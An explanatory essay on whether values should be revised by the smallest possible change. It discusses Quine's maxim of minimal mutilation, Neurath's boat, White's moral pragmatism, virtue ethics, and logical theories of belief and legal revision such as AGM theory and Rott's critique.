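# Minimal mutilation and Neurath's boat: should values be revised by the smallest possible change?

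## What Quine and Neurath said about revising from within

A value system is the set of principles, preferences and particular judgements by which a person or group decides what is good and what ought to be done. People have to revise their value systems when they meet an argument they cannot answer or learn a fact that makes an old rule look pointless. A common piece of advice is to change as little as possible. Philosophers call this minimal mutilation, after a phrase of the American logician W. V. Quine (1908–2000). They often pair it with an image from the Austrian social scientist Otto Neurath (1882–1945), who compared people in search of knowledge to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea.

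Quine was writing about science and logic, and Neurath about economics, history and the language of science. What each said matters a good deal in deciding whether their ideas also suit values, and whether to aim for small changes at all.

### A murder with three suspects

Quine held that we test groups of beliefs, rather than single beliefs, against the evidence. Quine and Ullian illustrate this in *The Web of Belief* (1978) with a murder case that has three suspects, Abbott, Babbitt and Cabot. Abbott's name is in the register of a respectable hotel in Albany, and Babbitt's brother-in-law testifies that Babbitt was visiting him in Brooklyn. Cabot says he was watching a ski meet in the Catskills, but he has only his word to support this. The house shows no sign of burglary, and nobody else seems to have stood to gain from the death. So an investigator believes that Abbott is innocent, that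 Babbitt is innocent, and that one of the three did it. These beliefs imply that Cabot did it, so she expects his alibi to fail. Then television footage shows Cabot on the sidelines of the ski meet.

Her prediction has failed, so at least one of the beliefs behind it is false, but she cannot tell from logic alone which one. She could restore consistency by giving up Abbott's innocence, Babbitt's innocence, the short list of suspects, or even Cabot's innocence if she is willing to explain away the footage. The hotel register is strong evidence for Abbott's innocence because the hotel is a good one, and the footage of Cabot is stronger evidence still. The weak points are Babbitt's innocence, because the brother-in-law may be lying, and the list, because a fourth person may profit. Dropping Babbitt's innocence would also mean no longer trusting the brother-in-law, while dropping the list would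 mean giving up her belief that no one else stood to gain. Quine and Ullian recommend the same procedure in general. They suggest finding the smallest group of beliefs that still contains the contradiction, since at least one of those beliefs must go, and comparing the support for each.

They think the most reasonable course, on such thin evidence, is to suspend judgement about both Babbitt and the list until more comes in, rather than accuse Babbitt. Accusing Babbitt would reverse one belief and leave the list alone, while suspending judgement affects two beliefs and reverses neither. Even in a puzzle with only four beliefs, anyone who wants to change as little as possible has to decide which of these is the smaller change.

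Quine thought the whole of human knowledge worked this way. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), he describes everything people believe, from casual geography to pure mathematics, as a single man-made fabric, the web of belief, that touches experience only along its edges. He held that a person can hold on to any statement by making drastic enough adjustments elsewhere, for instance by pleading hallucination, and that no statement is safe from revision, including the laws of logic. He later spoke more modestly of clusters of sentences just large enough to imply something observable, and a cluster is enough for the murder case. Verhaegh argues in *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism* that Quine shifted his emphasis but never gave up the earlier view.

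Verhaegh also retells the standard example from astronomy. Uranus and Mercury both strayed from the orbits that astronomers had computed with Newton's law of gravitation, and the two problems looked alike at first. For Uranus, astronomers made a small repair. They kept the law, posited another planet, and found Neptune. They tried the same repair for Mercury, with a hypothetical planet called Vulcan, but it failed, and physicists eventually gave up Newton's law for Einstein's theory.

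Some repairs are still more sensible than others. The philosopher Elliott Sober objected to Quine that when a woman takes a pregnancy test, the result, whatever it is, gives her no reason to change her mind about how reliable such tests are. Verhaegh replies that Quine could agree. Quine claimed only that logic permits her to change her mind about the test, and he looked to other considerations to explain why she shouldn't.

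### The maxim and what Quine weighed against it

The best known of those considerations is the advice to disturb the system least. In 1951 Quine presented it more as an observation than as advice, writing of "our natural tendency to disturb the total system as little as possible". Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street, and walks down it without finding any, drops that belief and a few related ones but leaves her beliefs about physics unchanged. By 1970 Quine was speaking of a "maxim of minimum mutilation", as Carlson (2015) records in *Logic and the Structure of the Web of Belief*. But people may well prefer small revisions without being right to, and *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* does little to justify the preference beyond remarking that the considerations which guide revision are, "where rational, pragmatic".

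Besides keeping changes small, Quine wanted the system to fit experience at its edge and the laws inside it to be simple. The lecture notes *PHL220. Quine and Ullian, C5 and C6* list five virtues that Quine and Ullian look for in a hypothesis: conservatism (fit with what one already believes), modesty (claiming no more than the alternatives do), simplicity, generality, and refutability. These can conflict. Quine's own example is a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by giving up the law of excluded middle, on which every statement is either true or not true. This would disturb the system enormously for the sake of simplicity, and he saw no difference in principle between it and the shift from Ptolemy to Kepler or from Newton to Einstein. Astronomers who cared only about keeping changes small could have kept adjusting Ptolemy's system for a long time.

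Quine never found a way to say how much disturbance a gain in simplicity justifies. Verhaegh points out that Quine's lists of maxims vary from book to book and that only simplicity and minimum mutilation appear on all of them. Yet in 1995 Quine conceded that nobody has a general measure of either one, much less a scale for weighing them against each other. So the maxim, as he left it, is something to consider when choosing a revision, but it doesn't provide a method for finding one.

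### Why some revisions disturb more than others

Quine put logic and mathematics at the centre of the web of belief and observation at its edge, and he said that a revision of logic would "reverberate intolerably" through the rest. Carlson thinks the generality of logical laws, which apply to every subject, cannot fully explain why it would. He points out in effect that someone can stop believing that all swans are white and still believe of many particular swans that they are white. In the same way, someone who rejects the law of excluded middle may still accept that Tom is either tall or not tall, because Tom is tall.

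One reply is that a person who drops a general law also loses every instance she accepted only because of the law, and a law of logic would have such instances in every field. Carlson grants this but asks why the person should mind. By assumption she had no other reason to believe those instances, and by Quine's own preference for economy she should be glad to lose them.

His explanation is that other beliefs depend on logic. People accept many statements only because they inferred them from other statements using a logical law. If they give up the law and find no substitute, they must find another reason for each of those conclusions or drop it. Logic also connects the interior of the web to its edge, because a principle of biology bears on observation only through what it implies. Someone who gave up the logical laws but kept the biology would be unable to understand how the biology could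 be true, though she would not be contradicting herself. Carlson calls such a position unstable rather than inconsistent, and suggests picturing the web as a wheel, with spokes that branch like trees from the hub to the rim.

On this account, the size of a revision depends on how much else rests on the thing revised, not on how firmly someone holds it. People are also reluctant to give up their observations, but that is because observation ties the system to the world. Hardly anyone would deny that there have been black dogs, though hardly anything follows from it. Mathematicians would be very reluctant to give up some laws of set theory that are far from obvious, because much else rests on them. Similarly, the value a person defends most strongly may support nothing else.

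The more our other beliefs depend on a belief, the more we must revise to remove it, whether it is true or false. The maxim therefore has the awkward consequence that a conservative reviser will protect a central mistake for longer than a peripheral one, simply because it is central. Carlson claims only that at present we see no way to do science without the laws of logic we have, not that logic is beyond revision.

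### Neurath's boat

In his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes compared his opinions to a building that he meant to tear down and rebuild from the ground up. Neurath thought there was no ground to build on. In 1913 he published an essay against Descartes on how people make decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Otto Neurath*, he dismissed the ideal of deciding everything by formal reasoning and calculation as "pseudorationalism". He argued that reasons usually aren't enough to settle a decision, and that people then need what he called an auxiliary motive, such as a convention or drawing lots.

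The boat first appeared in the same year, in a paper on the economics of war. *Neurath's Ship Metaphor* (Zovko and Renić, 2024) collects the versions, which differ in useful ways. In the 1913 version, the seamen cannot put into harbour, so they can never build a ship from scratch. They replace plank after plank with timber they carry on board, and a new ship gradually emerges from the old one.

Neurath used the ship image again in 1921, in an attack on Oswald Spengler, whose hugely popular *The Decline of the West* foretold the fall of Western civilisation. This time he added that when the sailors take a beam away, they must put a new one in its place at once, using the rest of the ship as support. He also said that by reusing the old timber and picking up whatever wood floats past, they can gradually end up with a ship "shaped entirely anew".

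The most famous version of the image, from 1932, was part of a dispute within the Vienna Circle, a group of scientifically minded philosophers that Neurath helped to lead. As Neurath read him, Rudolf Carnap wanted to build science from records of immediate experience that need no checking. Neurath answered that science cannot start from scratch, and that scientists are like sailors who can never take their ship apart in dry dock and rebuild it from the best components. He argued that scientific language always keeps some vague everyday words, and that making it more precise in one place may bring worse vagueness in another. He also held that scientists may strike out a record of an observation if it conflicts with a theory. In his 1944 version, the sailors turn a clumsy, roundish vessel into one shaped like a fish.

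### Keeping enough and keeping as much as possible

Quine made the boat famous. He used Neurath's 1932 sentence, in German, as the motto of *Word and Object* (1960), and in the text he described rebuilding the boat "plank by plank while staying afloat in it". The boat and the maxim of minimal mutilation are separate thoughts, though since then it has been natural to hear them as one, roughly that sensible people make small changes.

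Neurath's sailors have to stand on their ship while they rebuild it, which limits how much they can take out at any one time. It doesn't limit how much they change in the end or give them a reason to prefer changing less. Suppose a ship has fifty beams and needs thirty of them in place to stay afloat. The crew can swap twenty at a time without sinking, so they can replace all fifty in three rounds. Under Quine's much stricter maxim of minimal mutilation, the crew should keep as much of the ship as they can. If one beam is rotten, they should replace only that beam.

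So one can accept Neurath's image of the boat and reject the maxim of minimal mutilation. A crew might decide that the round hull was a mistake from the beginning and spend years reshaping it, throwing sound timber overboard. Neurath's own politics were not cautious. In 1919 he ran the central planning office of Bavaria's short-lived socialist government, with a programme for the full socialisation of the economy.

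One can also accept the maxim of minimal mutilation and reject Neurath's image of the boat. Someone who agrees with Descartes that inquiry has a secure foundation may rebuild from that foundation and still want to keep every old opinion it can support.

Even over a long series of small repairs, the maxim of minimal mutilation allows less change than Neurath's boat does. A crew that replaces only rotten beams, one at a time, will end up with an entirely new ship only if every beam happens to rot. Each new beam also has to fit the gap the old one left, so a round hull mended this way for a century is likely to stay round. To reach the fish shape Neurath described in 1944, someone has to cut a beam that fits the ship they want and accept a worse fit with the ship they have.

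### Would the ship sink?

Zovko and Renić object to the boat comparison itself. They say that pulling a plank out of a hull on the open sea would sink the ship, and that every sailor knows repairs belong in a dock. They find it especially embarrassing that Neurath and Quine, both declared empiricists, chose a comparison that would fail any practical test, and they partly blame this on Neurath having spent most of his life in a mountainous inland country.

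Neurath did see the danger, which is why he insisted in 1921 that the new beam go in at once. Still, the objection has some force when applied to beliefs. There may be parts of a belief system that people cannot give up even briefly while they look for a replacement, because they need those parts in order to look. The laws of logic, as Carlson describes them, are the clearest candidates. For these parts, the method needs to be amended so that people first build the substitute alongside the old part and begin relying on it before they remove anything. If nobody can do that, the old part has to stay, even if it is faulty.

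Ships need a dock, but the objection doesn't show that thinkers have one. If Zovko and Renić are right that some hull repairs require a dock, and Neurath is right that we can never reach one, then some errors are beyond repair, which is a gloomier conclusion than either side draws. Zovko and Renić do believe in something firmer than the ship. They argue, appealing to Kant, that the agreement of scientists cannot by itself settle what is reasonable, because philosophers must first work out what rationality, judgement and truth are. That is a serious argument against Neurath, but it doesn't depend on how ships are repaired.

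They also quote the German philosopher Paul Lorenzen, who gave the story a different ending. Lorenzen reasoned in 1968 that if there is no land within reach, our ancestors must have been able to swim and must have built the first raft out of whatever wood they had. Philosophers could imagine themselves back in the water and retrace how it was done. Lorenzen thus accepts that there is no land to return to but still hopes to begin again from nothing. Neurath would presumably have objected that Lorenzen would need to use a language he already had.

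### What values would need

Quine wrote little about ethics, and philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs belong in his web of belief. Applying his advice to a value system requires at least something that forces a revision, a choice of what to revise, and a way to measure how large a revision is.

In the murder case, the footage forced the revision. Evidence like that rarely forces us to revise a value. The pressure more often comes from our other values. Suppose a woman believes that people must always keep their promises, but also that she was right to miss a lunch she had promised to attend in order to drive an injured stranger to hospital. She has to revise at least one of these beliefs. Philosophers use the term "reflective equilibrium" for adjusting principles and particular judgements to each other until they fit together.

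She can take back the judgement and conclude that she should have gone to lunch, give up the principle, or add an exception for emergencies. It isn't obvious which of these is the smallest change. Taking back the judgement alters a single verdict, but it also commits her to driving past the next injured stranger. Giving up the principle removes one sentence, but perhaps also her reasons for repaying debts and honouring contracts. The exception leaves most of her conduct as it was, but if her only reason for it is that it resolves this difficulty, it is ad hoc, and she could do the same in the next one. Logicians and decision theorists have since worked out exact measures of change for sets of rules and for rankings of preferences. Quine's maxim came without such a measure, so she has to decide for herself what kind of change to minimize.

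## A moral argument whose conclusion one rejects

Morton White (1917–2016), for a time Quine's colleague at Harvard, thought that the web of belief should include values as well as facts. He illustrated this with an example in *What Is and What Ought to Be Done* (1981) and again in an essay he reprinted in *From a Philosophical Point of View*. As Sinclair (2011) describes it in *Morton White's Moral Pragmatism*, a woman has ended her pregnancy. She believes that anyone who takes the life of a human being "does something that ought not to be done", that every living fetus in a human womb is a human being, and that she took the life of a fetus in her womb. These beliefs imply that she did something she ought not to have done, yet she doesn't feel that she did anything wrong.

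White handles this as Quine would handle a failed prediction, and leaves open what she should revise. She can give up the moral principle, the claim about fetuses, the claim that she took the life of a fetus, or even the law of logic used to reach the conclusion. White also lets her keep all these beliefs and discount the feeling, if she has stronger reasons for the conclusion than against it.

### Looking for the smallest change

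White adopted Quine's maxim of minimal mutilation along with his web of belief. According to Chokr's review of White's *A Philosophy of Culture*, White wanted inquirers in every field to be conservative in revising what they had inherited, and also to care about simplicity and elegance.

Minimal mutilation rules out two of the woman's options. Rejecting a law of logic would disturb nearly everything else she believes. Denying that she took the life of a fetus would mean distrusting her memory and her doctor's records. She could still give up the principle, the claim about fetuses, or the feeling.

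If she drops the principle altogether, she may lose her reason for condemning murder, so she would do better to narrow it. Most people who say that it is wrong to take a human life already make an exception for self-defence, and one more exception would change few of their other verdicts. But she needs a reason for the exception, or it will be ad hoc. She might say that nobody has to keep another human being alive with her own body. That reason also bears on other cases, such as whether a father may refuse to give bone marrow to his sick child, so the change is no longer so small.

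Denying that a fetus is a human being may require a woman to change more than that one classification, depending on what else she believes. If she has never thought much about embryos, she can drop the belief and carry on as before. If she is a Catholic who holds that every human life begins at conception, she must also reconsider the spare embryos in fertility clinics and the Church that taught her. So two women could start with the same three premises and the same feeling, follow the same maxim, and correctly make different revisions.

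She might instead decide that "human being" has two meanings. She could say that a fetus belongs to the human species but is not yet a person, and that the principle protects only persons. She would then keep both of her old sentences, though one of them would no longer mean what it did. She cannot tell from the maxim whether this change is as small as it looks.

If only beliefs count, though, the smallest change is to dismiss the feeling, because she then gives up no belief and only accepts a consequence of the ones she has. By that count, anyone who accepts the premises of a valid argument should accept its conclusion, however repugnant she finds it. A chemist who counted only changes to her theories could likewise keep them all by ignoring her observations. Quine avoided this because he also wanted the system to fit experience. Anyone who applies his maxim to values therefore has to say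 what, if anything, takes the place of experience.

### Feelings of obligation as evidence

White answered that feelings of obligation take its place, alongside what we see and hear. He compared the woman to a scientist who predicts that litmus paper will look red and then sees green. In White's picture, descriptive beliefs connect with the senses, moral conclusions connect with feelings of obligation, and moral principles link the beliefs to the conclusions. We test all three together. The feelings are fallible, and we may overrule them just as we may overrule a glance at the litmus paper.

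A person may therefore change her description of an act because of her moral assessment of it. Pihlström (2011), in *Morton White's Philosophy of Culture*, notes that such situations are rare. Such a change also sounds like wishful thinking, since the woman would be deciding what a fetus is based on how she feels about what she did.

In *Neopragmatist epistemology for ethics and the sciences*, Müller (2020) defends this kind of reasoning with a murder story. Suppose we believe that our gardener is always morally faultless and that killing a human being is always wrong. We can infer that the gardener did not kill the cook. If the cook is found dead and the clues point to the gardener, we may be so sure of our moral beliefs that we expect to find a mistake in the detective's reasoning.

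That seems reasonable, but largely because we have watched the gardener for years and are weighing that evidence against what the detective found. The woman's feeling is not evidence about embryos in the same way. It can count against her second premise only if "human being" already has a moral meaning there, such as a being with a right to life. If she means only a member of the species, biologists should settle that premise, and she should look for the fault in her principle.

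Müller also concludes from the story that observation can show that a moral outlook contains a mistake, since if we see the gardener kill the cook, at least one of our two moral beliefs is false. He is right, but the observation gives us little reason to doubt the principle about killing. Someone who thinks killing is always wrong, and has no special faith in gardeners, will watch the murder and conclude that the gardener did wrong. No killing she could witness would count against her principle. Müller warns against overstating the parallel between science and ethics, and grants that observation matters more in science.

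### Quine's objection

Quine set out his view of ethics in *On the Nature of Moral Values* (1978), his only essay on the subject. He thought that moral values grow out of inborn likes and dislikes, which upbringing shapes. People learn to value some things as means to what they enjoy, and in time they come to value those things for themselves. Moralities differ because parents and communities reward and punish different conduct, but they differ less than tastes do because societies press their members to conform in moral matters.

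Writing about moral disagreement, Quine regretted what he called the "methodological infirmity" of ethics compared with science. Alican (2021), in *Quine on Ethics*, divides this complaint into claims about evidence, justification, truth and objectivity, and finds the same idea behind all of them. A scientist can test a prediction against what nature does, but, Quine wrote, "we can judge the morality of an act only by our moral standards themselves". So science keeps some claim to truth as correspondence with the world, while ethics has to settle for coherence among its own statements.

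His argument depends on what he called observation sentences, such as "It's raining" and "That's a rabbit", on which all speakers of the language will give the same verdict in the same circumstances. Scientists with rival theories can use them to settle a dispute, because both sides accept the result of the test.

In a 1986 reply to White, Quine asked whether "That's outrageous" could be such a sentence. He granted as a best case that some acts, such as stealing a wreath, might strike every witness as outrageous on sight. But he said people also apply the sentence to acts they condemn only because they know something other witnesses don't. For example, a man's signing a contract is outrageous only to those who know he means to break it. Quine concluded that emotions, unlike sensations, don't correspond reliably to what everyone present can see.

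### How much of the objection survives

White relied on Quine's admission that sentences can be more or less observational. If only most speakers have to agree, "That's outrageous" may count as observational, and Quine himself relaxed the requirement when he discussed small groups of scientists. White added that scientists with instruments sometimes say "That's green" because of knowledge about wavelengths that most people lack. People can also withdraw reports of what they see, as they can withdraw reports of what they feel.

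Owen Flanagan, another American philosopher sympathetic to Quine, thought "outrageous" was too general to be a good choice. He proposed a sentence that says it is cruel of a man to torture a disabled person, and thought it came close to "That's a rabbit". Jay Campbell objected that the sentence combines a description with the verdict "That's cruel", and that whether people apply this verdict depends on beliefs they don't all share.

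Sinclair points out that Campbell's test is too strict for Quine's later views. Quine came to accept that all of an adult's observation sentences depend somewhat on other beliefs. He needed only some sentences that depend very little on such beliefs and that a child can learn largely from the circumstances in which people use them. Sinclair thinks "That's outrageous" fails this weaker test and "That's cruel" probably fails too, but "That's bad" passes, because a child can learn much of its use from a parent's promptings. So he thinks ethics has some basis in observation.

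Sinclair is more critical of White's use of feelings of obligation. In White's account, the woman's sense of having done right or wrong comes from her moral principles, so it depends heavily on other beliefs and cannot be the sort of checkpoint Quine wanted. Sinclair still counts such feelings among the things her moral beliefs have to fit. He also thinks Quine and White both overemphasized observation, since people justify many beliefs outside ethics with information that they don't all share at first but can easily obtain.

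These replies refute the claim that moral sentences cannot be observational. They do less to show that moral observation has the independence Quine admired in science. Children everywhere learn "It's raining" from rain, but a child learns "That's bad" from whatever her parents disapprove of, which may be hitting her brother in one house and eating pork in another. Where the parents agree, the children will agree too, but their agreement doesn't test what the parents taught them. White's reply has the same weakness, because "That's outrageous" would pass his relaxed test in a town where most people find a mixed-race couple outrageous. Pihlström similarly objects that an ethics resting on what most speakers are disposed to say becomes relative to the community.

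Flanagan also proposed that we test a moral code in practice by seeing how well it serves our ends. Oyedola and Oyedola (2012), in *On Gibson's Defence of Quinean Ethics*, report that Roger Gibson, a leading interpreter of Quine, replied that practice can test values we hold as means but not our ultimate ends. A school can find out whether caning helps children learn, but it can't find out in the same way whether learning matters more than obedience. Alican likewise argues that we need moral standards before we can judge consequences. Gibson's point seems right to me but incomplete, because seeing what they must give up for an end often makes people care about it less, although no observation requires them to.

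Michele Moody-Adams rejected the comparison instead, arguing that ethics is different from science and no worse for it, and Oyedola and Oyedola agree that the two have different goals and methods. Alican accepts the difference but says it doesn't refute Quine's point, because Quine claimed only that ethics lacks the kind of check science has, not that it is useless or unreliable as a guide to conduct.

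That lack matters a great deal for the woman in White's example, because people do not agree about abortion on sight. Even if "That's bad" is an observation sentence, it won't settle her case. Another woman may feel the opposite, or she herself may feel both that she had to end the pregnancy and that it was wrong. Pihlström thinks moral tragedies of this kind may be unavoidable. If he is right, talking herself out of one feeling could restore consistency but leave her understanding her situation less well.

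Minimal mutilation also has more influence on what people end up believing when observation has less. Two chemists who start with different theories and revise them as little as possible still have to account for the same litmus test results. But if two people start with different moral principles and have feelings that match them, each can keep making small revisions for life without their views getting any closer.

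### Neurath's boat in virtue ethics

Some philosophers accept that moral reasoning has to start from an existing outlook but deny that this discredits the reasoning. John McDowell and Rosalind Hursthouse, who both draw on Aristotle's account of the virtues, use Neurath's boat to explain why.

In *Mind and World* (1994), McDowell argues that we can examine any part of our ethical outlook, but only while relying on the rest, like a sailor who overhauls his ship while it is afloat. He thinks this allows large changes. We may have to throw out inherited ways of thinking and even form new concepts, though he admits that new concepts are harder to fit into Neurath's image.

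McDowell also doubts that a firmer foundation would help. In *Two Sorts of Naturalism*, he imagines a wolf that gains the ability to reason. The wolf may agree that wolves need to hunt in packs and still ask why it should join in, when it could let the others hunt and share the meat. Facts about what wolves need don't answer that question, and he thinks facts about human nature likewise won't give someone a reason to be just if she can see none from her current outlook.

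Hursthouse uses the boat in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999) to explain how we can check whether the traits we call virtues really are virtues, which she defines as traits human beings need in order to flourish. She doesn't expect to prove this to someone with no ethical outlook, or with a wicked one, because people's values affect what they count as flourishing. But she proposes testing a trait by asking whether it helps people to survive, to continue the species, to enjoy life and avoid pain in the ways characteristic of human beings, and to live together in a group that functions well.

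The objection to this approach is that people may judge an outlook by its own standards and so approve of it. A man raised on a code of honour might believe that courage requires him to avenge every insult. To test this belief, he asks whether avengers flourish. But he judges flourishing by the same code, so when he looks at a neighbour who let an insult pass and now lives quietly with his family, he sees a wretched life.

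An appeal to Hursthouse's four ends is harder for him to dismiss, because he can see for himself that feuds kill young men and divide villages. But he might reply that a village without honour isn't functioning well, however many people survive in it. Hursthouse leaves room for this reply because she says human beings pursue these ends in whatever ways they can rightly see as good, and he will use his code to decide what is good.

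Still, Neurath's boat allows him to give up the code. He also loves his sons, and if a feud kills one of them, that love may give him a reason to question his beliefs about honour. The danger grows if he accepts minimal mutilation as well. Much of his life depends on the code, including his friendships, his marriage and his respect for his father, so almost any other change will look smaller than giving it up. Whether people have corrected errors this central from within their own values is partly a question for historians.

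Müller describes a pacifist who protects her principle in much the same way. She believes there is always a peaceful way out of a violent conflict, and when one proposal fails she looks for another. Müller compares her to physicists, who respond to an apparent failure of the conservation of energy by looking for a kind of energy they had overlooked. But physicists can measure the new kind of energy in other experiments. After a massacre, the pacifist can always say there was a peaceful solution nobody tried, and nobody can go back to test whether it would have worked.

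Müller doesn't think she should hold out for ever. She may have to abandon the principle if it keeps her from responding fruitfully to what happens, and he suggests that despair can be a sign that she has reached that point. This is a weak check, because she has to interpret her despair. She may take it as evidence against pacifism or as a failure of nerve, just as the man with the code of honour may take his grief as a reason to end the feud or to kill again.

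## Removing one rule from a legal code

A town has three rules for its park. Rule A lets deliveries enter, rule B lets anything that may enter use the main path, and rule D requires owners to keep dogs on a lead. After a van knocks over a pram, the council wants to repeal the permission for deliveries to use the main path. But that permission isn't a separate rule. It follows from A and B together, so the council has to drop one of them, and the decision to repeal the permission doesn't determine which.

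In *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic* (1981), the Argentine philosopher of law Carlos Alchourrón and the Australian logician David Makinson treated repeals of this kind as a mathematical problem. Tamargo et al. (2021) credit them with the first logical study of how legal codes change. Alchourrón and Makinson used the legal term "derogation" for removing a norm together with whatever in the code implies it.

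The council can start with the largest parts of the code that it could keep, which logicians call remainders. A remainder does not imply the unwanted norm, but would if any other rule from the old code were put back. The park's code has two remainders, {A, D} and {B, D}. If the council keeps {A, D}, vans may enter but have no right to the path. If it keeps {B, D}, vans have no right to enter, and everyone else who may enter can still use the path. A council that cannot decide might keep only D, the rule the two remainders share. That treats A and B equally, but it repeals two rules when repealing one would be enough.

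So the advice to change as little as possible rules out {D} but doesn't decide between {A, D} and {B, D}. Alchourrón and Makinson proposed ranking the rules and using that ranking to rank the remainders. If A is a national statute and B a local bylaw, the council should keep {A, D} because A has more authority, even though {A, D} is no closer to the old code than {B, D} is.

Lawyers already have such rankings. *Normative Change* (Maranhão, Casini and colleagues, 2022) lists three: a rule from a higher authority beats one from a lower authority, a newer rule beats an older one, and a more specific rule beats a more general one. The last two can conflict. Suppose a new statute lets companies that run federal roads exploit the roadsides commercially, while an older rule lets electricity distributors use roadsides for their lines. If a road company demands a fee from a distributor, giving priority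 to the newer rule favours the company, while giving priority to the more specific rule seems to favour the distributor. Lawyers could also dispute which rule is more specific, since the older one is about a particular kind of user and the newer one about a particular kind of land.

### From laws to beliefs

In 1985 the two men published a more general theory with Peter Gärdenfors, a Swedish philosopher who had been working on conditional sentences. Logicians call it AGM theory, after the authors' initials. It is still the core of the subject, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006). The theory represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, which includes everything that follows logically from them. Nobody has thought of all those sentences, so the American philosopher Isaac Levi suggested reading K as what the person is committed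 to believing.

She can change K in three ways. Expansion adds a sentence p and whatever then follows, and removes nothing. Contraction removes p and enough other sentences that p no longer follows. Revision adds p and removes whatever conflicts with it. A rule known as the Levi identity reduces revision to the other two operations. To revise by p, she first contracts by its negation, ¬p, and then expands by p:

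K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

AGM theory also uses remainders for contraction, but they give odd results when a set contains all its own consequences. The town's code implies that deliveries may use the path, so it also implies a sentence nobody would bother to assert, "if dogs must be on a lead, deliveries may use the path". Some remainders of the enlarged code avoid the conclusion about deliveries by keeping this sentence and dropping the rule about dogs. If the council keeps only what all the remainders share, it therefore loses rule D as well.

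To exclude such options, the person needs a selection function, γ, which picks out the best remainders. She then keeps whatever the selected remainders have in common. If K ⊥ p stands for the set of all remainders, the result is

K ÷ p = ⋂ γ(K ⊥ p)

The three authors called this partial meet contraction, "meet" being a mathematician's word for what several sets share.

Selecting a single remainder leaves a person with a firm opinion about everything once the new belief is added, even though it loses the least and so looks like the purest form of minimal mutilation. Suppose Ann believes that the park is closed today. She is then committed to "the park is closed or it rained in Lisbon on 1 May 1400" and to "the park is closed or it did not rain in Lisbon on 1 May 1400". When she learns that the park is open, she has to give up at least one of these sentences, because together they imply that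 it is closed. But a single remainder is as large as possible, so it always keeps one of them. Once she adds that the park is open, she has a firm opinion about whether it rained in Lisbon that day, and the same reasoning applies to every other question.

Selecting all the remainders is just as bad, because Ann would then believe only that the park is open and whatever follows from that. A sensible selection lies somewhere in between, and it gives up more than logic requires.

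Gärdenfors proposed to guide the selection by epistemic entrenchment, a ranking of beliefs by how much they contribute to inquiry and so how reluctant a person should be to give them up. Laws of nature should usually rank above single facts because they explain more. If one belief implies another, the second must be at least as entrenched as the first, since nobody can drop the second and keep the first. When a person removes p, another belief q survives if "p or q" is more entrenched than p. Roughly, q survives if she has grounds for it that would remain after she stopped believing p. Logicians have proved that this method yields exactly the same contractions as choosing among remainders with a transitive ranking.

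### Putting a belief back

AGM theory also has a postulate meant to keep losses small, called recovery. If a person removes p and then adds it again, she must get back everything she had:

K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

Recovery suits someone who stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket and then finds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a case that recovery doesn't suit. A man reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend tells him the book is a novel, so he stops believing that she had any children. Later a reliable source tells him that she did have a child. Recovery then requires him to believe again that she had a son and a daughter, although his only source for that is the novel.

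The trouble again comes from a sentence nobody would assert, "if she had a child, she had a son", which follows from "she had a son". This conditional doesn't help prove that she had a child, so every remainder keeps it. As soon as the reader believes again that she had a child, the conditional implies that she had a son.

Recovery has proved hard to replace. One apparently weaker postulate lets a person drop a belief only if it helps in some way to imply p, but for sets that contain all their consequences, this postulate implies recovery. Another proposal, severe withdrawal, avoids recovery but can make a person lose one belief when she gives up an unrelated one. Suppose a scholar believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. Under severe withdrawal, there is at least one of these beliefs that she could not give up without also losing the other.

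The Cleopatra problem disappears if the theory works with a belief base, a list of the beliefs a person holds independently, from which the rest follow. The reader's list includes the beliefs that Cleopatra had a son and that she had a daughter. When he stops believing that she had a child, he crosses out both, and nothing left on the list brings them back.

With belief bases, two people can believe the same things and still revise differently. Abe and Bob both expect the Liberal Party to support a steel subsidy, and both expect Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, to vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob's basic beliefs are that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. When they learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. The same must be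 true of values. Two people who condemn the same acts for different reasons may disagree about them once one of the reasons fails.

### Rott's first observation

AGM theorists have often presented their theory as the exact form of minimal mutilation. In *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, Hans Rott collects such statements, including one from a chapter he co-wrote, and argues that they are wrong. He rejects the principle that a person who accepts new information should change her old beliefs as little as possible, and the principle that when she has a choice, she should give up her least entrenched beliefs.

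Rott argues against the first principle using the most obvious measure of change, the set of sentences the believer loses or gains. One revision is closer to the old beliefs than another if the other changes all the same sentences and at least one more. He proves that when the new information contradicts the old beliefs, no revision is closer than any other, as long as the revisions are consistent and contain all their consequences.

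Suppose Ann believes that the park is closed and the library is open, and then learns that the park is open. She could keep her belief about the library or forget it. If she keeps it, she gains the belief "the park and the library are both open", which she did not have before. If she forgets it, she loses the library belief but does not gain this new one. Each revision changes a belief that the other leaves alone, so comparing which beliefs they change does not make either one the smaller change, even though keeping the library belief surely looks smaller.

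The general proof works the same way. Let p be the new information, and let K′ and K″ be two different revisions that contain it. One of them, say K″, contains a sentence q that K′ lacks.

- The old set K contained "not p", and therefore "not p, or q". K″ contains this too, because it contains q. K′ cannot contain it, because together with p it would imply q. So K′ changes a sentence that K″ leaves alone.
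- K″ contains "p and q". K does not, because it is consistent and contains "not p", and K′ does not, because it lacks q. So K″ changes a sentence that K′ leaves alone.

Counting the changes makes matters worse, because forgetting a belief can count as a smaller change than keeping it. Suppose the only questions are whether the park, the library and the café are open, and Ann has no opinion about the café. If we count logically equivalent sentences as one, there are 256 sentences about these questions. Ann's new beliefs differ from her old ones on 96 of them if she keeps her belief about the library, but on only 72 if she forgets it. The more she remembers, the more new consequences she can draw from what she has just learned, and each one counts as a change.

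### Keeping the weaker belief

Rott's second observation is about entrenchment. Suppose Ann firmly believes that the mayor takes no bribes. She also believes, on a neighbour's word, that the mayor's brother won the contract to pave the town square. So she is also quite firmly committed to "if the brother won the contract, the mayor takes no bribes", because it follows from her first belief. Then she learns that the mayor does take bribes. The neighbour's story and the conditional together imply that he doesn't, so she must give up at least one of them. According to the second principle, she should give up the story, which is less entrenched. But the accepted AGM method may have her keep the story and give up the conditional.

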